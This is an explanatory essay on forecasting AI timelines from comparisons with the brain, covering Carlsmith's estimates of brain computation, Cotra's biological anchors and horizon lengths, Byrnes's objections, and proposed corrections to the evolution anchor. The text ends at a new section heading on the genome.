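# Can the brain's learning be compared with machine learning to forecast AI timelines, and what must the comparison leave out?

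## Why would anyone use the brain to forecast AI?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give a probability for each of many years instead of a single date. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) summarized one well-known timeline as more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

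The level of ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", which they define by its effects. While working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra produced the timeline that Karnofsky summarized. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

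### Why forecasters start from computation

Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters have no past cases to average. Instead, they look for an ingredient of AI that they can measure, that has grown steadily, and whose scarcity probably limits progress. They then extrapolate its growth.

Computation is better suited to forecasting than data or algorithms because only computation has a standard unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made this case in a 2022 guide to Cotra's work. Researchers had proposed many of today's successful network designs decades earlier, but the designs became competitive only once more computation was available. By Epoch AI's figures, computation had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012, though the figure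 for algorithms comes from image recognition alone.

A forecaster can't predict when AGI will arrive from the growth in computing power alone, without an estimate of how much computation AGI requires. The brain is the only working example of general intelligence available to measure, so it offers a basis for that estimate.

### Brains, networks and training

The brain's main signaling cells are neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fiber. The fiber ends in synapses, junctions with other cells, where the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists summarize the strength of that effect as a synaptic weight, as Joseph Carlsmith (2020) describes in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take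 to Match the Human Brain?* The weights change with the history of activity in the two cells, and this is one of the main ways a brain learns.

An artificial neural network keeps this outline and drops nearly everything else. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on a number. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) points out that the weights, also called parameters, correspond more closely to synapses than to neurons. The brain has far more synapses than neurons, with AI Impacts giving figures of about 10^11 neurons and between 1.8 and 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Neuron counts can also mislead because most neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* puts the cerebellum's share at about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

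A new network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The network produces a guess, and the training program compares it with the correct label and computes an error, L. For each weight w the program then works out the gradient, ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step the other way:

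new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient for one weight is 2 and η is 0.001, that weight falls by 0.002. Gradient-based training consists of millions of such steps.

Language models go through this process in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use a large share of everything people have written. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and receives a score. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

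Training a model takes much more computation than running it, because training involves running it an enormous number of times. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, trained on about five million games, whereas playing an opponent takes only one. For this reason, forecasters measure the computing power needed to run a model as a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the computation needed to train it as a total, in FLOP.

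Early forecasts based on the brain focused on computing speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. They knew that such a computer would also need software, and they gave further arguments for why the software would follow. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts still underestimated how much it would take to find the right program. The hardware record supports her view. Carlsmith's best guess was that running a model that matches the brain's abilities would take around 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer already had about 400 times that capacity, but nobody knew what program would give it those abilities. Cotra's own forecast treats training as the search for that program and tries to estimate how much computation the search would take.

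### The inference in four premises

The argument from a brain to a date has the following form.

1. The brain reaches general intelligence with an amount R of some resource, usually computation.
2. A machine will need k times R, where k is an inefficiency factor.
3. An amount k times R becomes affordable in year Y.
4. By year Y, someone knows an algorithm that can turn that amount into general intelligence.

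The conclusion is that AGI arrives in about year Y.

Much of the method's appeal is that even a large error about the brain changes the forecast by only a few years. Let C be the largest amount of training computation that anyone can afford today, and let g be the factor by which C grows each year. The number of years left is then log(kR/C) divided by log(g). If AGI needs a million times today's amount and g is 4, the wait is about ten years. A tenfold error about the brain moves that date by less than two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a severe critic of the method, gives this defense to an imaginary Moravec in a dialogue (Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*): two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only seven years or so. The defense works only if the errors are small. Cotra told Filan that her model's estimates of the training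 requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, which is more than 36 years of growth at fourfold a year.

People clearly think, so the weak point in the premise about the brain is the amount R. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what they want to know. R might be what a brain computes in a second, what it computes during a childhood, or what was computed over the whole of the evolution that produced it. R might also omit something essential. Carlsmith sets aside memory and the speed at which information moves, and he notes that many tasks depend partly on a body or on processing outside the brain. If people owe their general intelligence largely to teachers, books and tools, then R doesn't measure what that intelligence required.

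The factor k could be wrong in either direction. Cotra put it above 1 because human designs tend to do worse than evolution's. Eyes have finer resolution than cameras and take fewer resources to build. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but take far more resources to make. She guessed that machine learning in 2020 was a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature. She then took off one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which left a model ten times the size of the brain.

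Yudkowsky argues that a skilled enough builder could get k below 1. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do an immense amount in parallel. A chip can perform a billion operations one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true.

These two positions are compatible, because Cotra was estimating k for the methods of 2020 and Yudkowsky was describing what better knowledge would allow. Together they show that k depends on how much the builders know, so it changes over time. Yudkowsky objects that anyone can graph computing power, but the growth of knowledge is hard to quantify and its effect on the computation required is almost unknown. Cotra replaced that unknown relation with a single number, an assumed yearly rate at which the requirement shrinks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio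 Anchors?* (2026) blames mainly that number for a forecast that now looks too late.

Whether the largest training runs become affordable depends on trends that could stop. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated that the most demanding kind, which trains a model ten times the brain's size on tasks that take days to months per attempt, would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. For such a run to become affordable, chips must keep getting cheaper, algorithms must keep improving and companies must keep raising their spending, possibly for decades. A stall in chip manufacturing, a collapse in investment or a government limit on large training runs would each interrupt at least one of these trends.

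The last premise, about the algorithm, used to be the hardest to defend. Gradient-based training makes it easier to defend, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecaster now has to assume only that someone will have a training procedure that finds intelligence, not that someone will understand it. Even that assumption may fail, because developers need a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and Karnofsky allows that arranging this may be prohibitively difficult. Developers can easily set up a million attempts at labeling a photograph, but not a million attempts at a year of scientific research. A working example also doesn't guarantee that anyone can copy it. Carlsmith cites the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its neural connections since 1986,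 yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

If a premise is false, the argument gives no reason to expect AGI in year Y, but AGI could still arrive earlier or later. Someone might build it before k times R is affordable, by combining many specialized systems or finding a much more efficient way to learn.

### Possibility, bound and date

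Forecasters have drawn three conclusions of very different strength from the comparison with the brain.

The weakest claim is that machine general intelligence is possible. Brains are physical and produce general intelligence, and most scientists accept that a computer could in principle perform the same cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky agrees that AGI will come eventually, partly for this reason. The argument requires no estimate of R or k, and it is equally consistent with AGI arriving in ten years or two hundred.

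A stronger conclusion puts an upper bound on the resources needed. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a bridge and knows of only one other, across the same river. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how many fewer would do. Similarly, his estimates of brain computation are amounts that are probably enough to run a system with human abilities, given the right software. The bound is less secure for training. Epoch AI suggests treating the date when one enormous training run becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI, since training a single giant model is a brute-force approach and someone may find a better one. The bound is soft because nobody has shown that brute force would succeed at that scale.

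A date is the strongest conclusion and needs all four premises. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says that Cotra's method cannot supply one. He says a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of assembling training data. He uses the method to limit which probabilities are reasonable. He would defend at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and would be mildly surprised if it had not arrived by 2060.

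A commenter on Cotra's original announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, made the opposite comparison, likening her framework to a real climate model. The commenter argued that someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can simply enter a higher requirement. They can, but the framework doesn't help them decide how much higher. The resulting date then depends on their guess, which makes Karnofsky's reading safer.

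### The inside view and the outside view

There are two broad ways to make or check a forecast. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from a model of how the thing works, as a mechanic does when she measures a car's worn brake pads and predicts that they will last another two months. Someone who takes the outside view goes by the record of similar cases, as an insurer does when he prices a nineteen-year-old's policy from the accident rate of other nineteen-year-olds.

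The four-premise argument is mainly an inside view, because it relies on a model of how AGI would be developed. Parts of it also draw on the outside view. For example, Cotra compares cameras with eyes to estimate k from the record of other human inventions. The outside view also gives a reason to distrust precise dates. Yudkowsky observes that people foresaw both nuclear weapons and powered flight, but some still thought each was fifty years away when it was only two, and others had expected them decades too soon. It is hard to choose which past cases to use as evidence. A forecaster who groups AGI with inventions that had a model in nature, such as flight, may reach a quite different answer from one who groups it with earlier predictions of AGI.

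## How is a brain turned into an amount of training compute?

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much a brain computes each second. Cotra (2020) used this estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to work out how much compute training might require.

### What a brain computes in a second

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He relies most on the one he calls mechanistic, in which he estimates how many operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's signaling closely enough to perform the same tasks. The basic event he counts is a spike arriving at a synapse. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike between 0.1 and 2 times a second, so roughly 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 of these events happen every second.

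The number of operations needed to imitate one event depends on how much detail matters. If a single addition is enough, the low end is 10^13 FLOP/s. If each event takes a hundred operations, because the signal's timing and the synapse's own learning matter too, the high end is around 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the whole range plausible. It spans about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because three uncertainties multiply: tenfold for the number of synapses, twentyfold for the firing rate and a hundredfold for the operations per event. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10^15 FLOP/s.

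The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do approximately. If a program matched a region that makes up 1% of the brain, matching the whole brain would take about a hundred times the program's computation. Carlsmith applied this method to the retina and the visual cortex but gave the results less weight, because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does and the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. He trusts the higher figures from some network models of retinal cells even less.

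The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Treating this as a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of useful work. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this ceiling.

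The communication method compares how fast signals travel between parts of a brain with how fast they travel between parts of a computer. He mentioned it only briefly, hoping that others would develop it, and had not vetted the estimates based on it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. The experts also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started with simple neuron models that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started with the full biological complexity and wanted evidence before removing any.

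More data might not settle that disagreement soon. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, and the two researchers could record every signal in it. Their analysis found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. A brain is far harder to record from, and nobody has its design.

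Later work on single neurons gives some support to those who start from complexity. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed networks five to eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

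This result makes it harder to believe that one addition per spike captures everything a neuron does. It is weaker evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low for the whole brain, because the networks imitated a simulation in fine detail, and the brain may not need all that detail from each cell. A network found by training may also use much more compute than the most efficient program that would do the same job. The result still shifts some probability toward the top of Carlsmith's range and beyond it. If imitating neurons well enough took a thousand times more compute than his central guess, matching the brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s, which is still below the physical ceiling.

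### A childhood's worth of computation

The simplest way to get from a rate to a total is to multiply by time. Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. The lifetime anchor is then

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

This is a small number by AI standards. DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft, at a cost of around a million dollars.

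Cotra centers the inefficiency factor for this anchor on 1,000, which she describes as somewhat arbitrary. This raises the requirement to 10^27 FLOP. The exponent is the sum of 15 for the brain's rate, 9 for the seconds and 3 for the inefficiency, because the three quantities are multiplied.

Cotra gave the inefficiency factor a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude. If Carlsmith's range, which extends 2 orders either side of 10^15, also represents one standard deviation, and the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 orders. The range within one standard deviation then runs from about 4 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP, before allowing for the extra weight that Cotra gave to high values. A perfect measurement of the brain's computation would reduce the lifetime anchor's uncertainty only from 5.4 orders to 5, because nearly all of it is about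 how efficiently a machine can learn.

Part of Cotra's distribution fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, but no company had built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to about 10^28 FLOP.

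### Model size and number of samples

Cotra relied mainly on a different calculation, which uses the brain to guess how large a model must be and uses machine learning to guess how much training a model of that size needs. She calls the results neural-network anchors. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that a language model's subjective second is the time it needs to process three or four words, however fast the machine runs. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of samples, the separate pieces of experience the model can learn from. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample.

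Cotra sets F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. To get from F to P she needs to know how hard each parameter works. In common network designs, one forward pass, in which an input goes through the network once, takes between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter. She assumes between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, for three reasons:

- A synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second.
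- People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4.
- Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds allow 4 to 10 actions a second.

Together these assumptions imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centers her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in a brain.

The number of samples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in one worked example, so a model with ten times the parameters needs 6.3 times the samples. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or roughly two per parameter.

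An error about the brain's computation therefore changes the training estimate more here than in the lifetime anchor. If the brain computes ten times more than Carlsmith thinks, F rises tenfold and the number of samples rises 6.3-fold, so the training requirement rises 63-fold. His range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes more than seven for training. If affordable computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error about the brain moves the forecast date by about three years, compared with less than two in the lifetime anchor.

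The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the environment in which the model learns, as Cotra says in a passage quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. This compute is negligible when the environment is a file of text, but it could be large if the model has to learn in a detailed simulated world.

### From one second to one year

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. The effect is clear almost at once if the model predicts the next word. If the model handles customer service calls, the effect might not be clear until the call ends a few minutes later. It might take months or years of experience to tell whether a change made a model better at picking up a new profession.

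With the central values above and a horizon of one second, the formula gives

10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

If H is a year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, and nothing else changes, the requirement is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude higher. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about twelve and a half years to cover the difference. None of this difference comes from the brain, since F and P are the same in both cases.

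Cotra argues for long horizons because she thinks that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that gradient-based training learns far less efficiently. Researchers might get around this with meta-learning, which uses slow, ordinary training to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning. Natural selection seems to have produced human learning in a similar way, over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra takes the length of a generation as a naive first guess for H.

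Cotra gives the example of a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, in about an hour of play. If a model with 3 × 10^9 parameters running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second is large enough, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. She thought this explained why nobody had yet trained such a model, since the models tried so far were too small and their horizons too short.

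She also lists ways to shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward an action that is likely to pay off later, as a parent praises a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills generalize, so a model trained on sums of many sizes may learn the rules of arithmetic. The lessons that need a long horizon may also be few and simple. OpenAI's Dota system played at a high standard with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

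Most real training would mix short and long samples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 99% of the samples last one second and 1% last a year, the average horizon is more than three and a half days, because the year-long samples account for almost all of the time. In another of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on, with horizons from one second to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra had no measurement for determining which share was right.

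Later evidence suggests that multiplying by H may overstate the compute needed. Researchers who varied the horizon in a small task, recognizing handwritten digits, found that the number of samples needed was the sum of one part that depended only on the task and another that grew in proportion to the horizon. When the task itself is hard, lengthening the horizon therefore adds less compute than the formula implies. However, useful rewards may also be rare in long tasks, a difficulty the experiment didn't capture.

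### The weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands and combined them with three other anchors: the lifetime anchor, one based on all the computation in the evolution of animal brains, and one that takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. She weighted each of the six by her probability that it best describes the minimum training compute required with the methods of 2020.

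| Anchor | Horizon length | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | 10^41 | 10% |
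| More than any anchor predicts | not used | none | 10% |

The medians come from full probability distributions, so they differ somewhat from what the formula gives with central values alone.

These weights are judgments, and Cotra presents them that way. She first estimated an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, though she could see how someone might say a third. She then divided the 80% among the anchors that require less compute, leaving 15% for the long-horizon anchor. The weights add up to 35% through the genome row and 65% through the medium-horizon row, so the overall median lies somewhere near the medium-horizon estimates. A forecaster who agrees with Cotra about the brain but thinks that predicting text teaches most of what matters would move weight to the short horizon and get a requirement thousands of times lower.

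She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% for two main reasons. If the anchor were right, transformative AI would have cost so little to train that some company would probably have built it already, or at least have built systems that earned far more than those of 2020 did. The anchor also conflicts with how much data machine learning uses. A model of the size she expects would need about 7 × 10^30 FLOP to train even with a one-second horizon, thousands of times the 10^27 that the lifetime anchor gives. The two figures could agree only if a model far smaller than a brain were enough, or if a large model could learn from far less data than existing ones.

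The argument from cheapness depends on companies already having a method that would work if they paid for enough computation. It is strong evidence against a low requirement for gradient-based training. Later models have added to that evidence. Epoch AI notes that Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the lifetime figure before any inefficiency factor, and PaLM did not transform the economy. But the argument gives no evidence about how much computation a more efficient, undiscovered method would need, because nobody could have used it yet.

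### Should the inefficiency factor be 1,000?

Cotra's strongest argument for a large factor is that machine learning systems already train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI's Dota system played for about 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason why a more capable one would need less data.

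She also compares human artifacts with natural ones, as she did with cameras and eyes, but this time she looks separately at the energy needed to run them and the energy needed to make them. Drawing on a brief survey by Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, she says that human artifacts tend to be about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than natural ones in the energy they use while running, and about 3 to 5 orders worse in the energy needed to make them. Training a model seems to her more like making an artifact than running one. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces, language and physical objects, and a model would need extra computation to catch up.

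Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in 2021. He considered a future in which researchers have discovered the brain's learning algorithm and run it on computers. He argued that the same algorithm should need about as much data on a computer as it does in a brain, so the amount GPT-3 needed is irrelevant.

Byrnes also argued that the comparison with artifacts counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s describes what a computer would have to do to match a brain, so it already includes the extra computation needed to do the brain's work on unsuitable hardware. Byrnes illustrated the problem with power use. He assumed that a computer performs about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, though he marked this figure as uncertain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the computer would draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain, which uses about 20 watts.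 Adding another factor of 1,000 because human artifacts are generally worse than natural ones would raise the prediction to 200 megawatts, even though the 200-kilowatt figure was already based on the performance of real hardware.

The double-counting objection is a good objection to the comparison with artifacts only where the machine learns as a brain does. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a brain's worth of processing for one second, not how many seconds of experience a learner needs, so his figure can't already include GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of reading. For gradient-based training, there is still direct evidence for a large factor.

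Byrnes went further and suggested that the factor could end up well below 1 after engineers had spent a few years improving their programs. Doing what a circuit does can take much less computation than simulating the circuit. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. The nervous system contains small circuits that produce steady rhythms, perhaps with 30 neurons passing a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer can replace such a circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

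The example shows that large savings are possible in some places, but not how common they are. One line can replace 30 neurons because a rhythm has a short description. Much of what an adult brain contains is learned knowledge, stored across some hundred trillion synapses or more, and nobody knows whether that has a short description too. Carlsmith's figure also comes from simplified models of neurons, so it already includes some of the possible savings.

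Byrnes set out four assumptions for his argument and said that he did not fully believe them:

- Human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
- People could understand it, although nobody does yet.
- Researchers will eventually work it out.

Byrnes's reply about data depends on the first two. His answer to Cotra's point about cheapness depends on the algorithm still being unknown, since companies can't use what nobody has discovered. The suggestion that the factor could fall below 1 depends on people being able to understand the algorithm, because a programmer can't write a shorter version of something she doesn't understand. In a discussion of the post, Byrnes accepted that if the algorithm were an intricate tangle, researchers would probably have to use automated search to find something that works. The result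 might look nothing like a brain, and its computing needs would be much harder to predict.

Cotra had largely set aside this kind of breakthrough. The lifetime anchor gives 10^27 FLOP with a factor of 1,000 and 10^24 FLOP with a factor of 1. The smaller amount would have cost about $10 million at 2020 prices.

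## Does training a model correspond to evolution, to childhood or to neither?

An adult's abilities have three sources. Natural selection shaped the genome that builds her brain, she has learned from her own experience since birth, and she has learned language, arithmetic and much else from other people, who mostly learned it from people before them. A new neural network starts without any of these three sources.

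A forecaster therefore has to decide which part of this history a training run replaces. If training corresponds to childhood, the lifetime anchor applies and training requires about 10^24 FLOP before any inefficiency factor. If it corresponds to evolution, the requirement in Cotra's report is about 10^41 FLOP. These estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or about 28 years of growth if training compute quadruples every year. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed spans only four orders of magnitude.

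Another mapping treats pretraining as a stand-in for evolution and schooling together. A person's later learning then corresponds to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without changing its weights. This is close to what Cotra calls meta-learning. In-context learning happens while the finished model runs, so it adds to the compute used in training. At Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a year of learning on the job would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

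| Mapping | What training replaces | What running the model replaces | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | One person's learning up to age 32 | An adult's work | 10^24 |
| Evolution plus schooling | The origin of the ability to learn, and a basic education | Later learning and work | 3 × 10^33 to 10^38, from Cotra's closest anchors |
| Evolution | All nervous activity since the first neurons | A whole life | 10^41 |

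Cotra relied mainly on her neural-network anchors, which match neither history, though her case for long horizons comes from evolution.

According to Scott Alexander's account in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky also suggested, reluctantly, an anchor somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner makes the most of its data. That range spans 17 orders of magnitude of computation.

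### How Cotra counts the computation in evolution

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals' nervous systems perform each second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex life, about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago.

She bases the rate on nematodes, tiny worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm. The total is

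10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, not much less than the worms' 10^25. But the human population was far smaller for most of history, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten gives this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41. At fourfold growth a year, the difference would move a forecast by more than six years.

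Cotra saw good reasons to think that developers could do better than evolution. The size of a wild population depends on what its habitat can support, not on any need to save computation. An animal with a slightly better brain may die by accident, so survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Developers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests. She still left the anchor at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as the chemistry inside early ancestors with very few neurons.

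### Corrections to the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collect the main criticisms and estimate how far each would move the figure. They distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to produce intelligence by an evolutionary method with modern tools, which several of the proposed corrections don't clearly separate.

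Critics most often object that Cotra counts the computation done by brains but leaves out the environment they evolved in. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argued that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect brains to it, and a large space of possible brain designs to search. She thought the environment could take a significant share of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

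Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations as rough guides. Minecraft needs hardware that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere used a machine capable of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt extended both over evolutionary time and got between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both figures are negligible next to 10^41.

However, one copy of Minecraft is a poor substitute for a world in which 10^21 worms look for food. Suppose that developers use 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate the environment, which is less than half of the anchor's figure for brains. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square meters, so each ten-meter square would get almost 10^12 FLOP/s, about what a modest graphics card provides. That could be enough for fairly detailed physics, but each worm's share would be only 4,000 FLOP/s. If every worm needed surroundings that took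 10^11 FLOP/s to simulate, the whole anchor would rise to about 10^48 FLOP.

The size of the correction therefore depends on how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this question and made little progress. They also noticed that an answer would change the basis of the anchor from a record of what evolution used to a guess about what it might have needed.

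Other corrections start from physics. The blogger Meandering Moose assumed 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and its surroundings, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that one FLOP per atom is almost certainly too little for a molecular simulation, that the factor of a million seems arbitrary, and that many of those atoms probably had no bearing on intelligence.

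Ege Erdil treated the Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that energy could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year at a temperature of 3 kelvin. Erdil then cut the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, for four reasons:

- A FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real systems use far more energy than the physical minimum.
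- Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution.
- The Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin.

This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of living things instead of the physical minimum. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, and 2 × 10^40 using the rate for the whole body. They regard both as upper limits, because most organisms probably process information less efficiently than people do. Both results are within a factor of five of Cotra's 10^41, which makes her figure more believable as an estimate of the computation done by nervous systems. The results don't establish how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process used.

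The last correction is for luck. People can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve only because they live on a planet where it did. If intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, most planets never produce it, and the Earth's history makes its evolution look easier than it usually is. Erdil estimated that this correction could add as much as six orders of magnitude, but he also gave a reason to add nothing. In the model he used, the unlikely steps are about 300 million years apart, whereas he thinks the abilities specific to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years. If so, they are probably not among the unlikely steps.

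These corrections matter most to people who use the anchor as an upper bound and argue that AI will arrive this century because even a rerun of evolution would become feasible. An environment that adds seven orders of magnitude to the compute required would delay such a rerun by almost 12 years if available compute grows fourfold a year, and by much longer if growth slows.

The evolution anchor has a more basic problem as an estimate of how much computation training will need. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the nervous systems of all animals combined perform in one second. If evolution were a good guide to how much computation each skill requires, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it played StarCraft at a high level. Someone who favors comparing training to evolution could reasonably reply that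 StarCraft is one narrow skill, and that evolution needed so much computation to produce a general ability to learn. But that would make evolution relevant only to that one ability.

### The genome as a set of parameters

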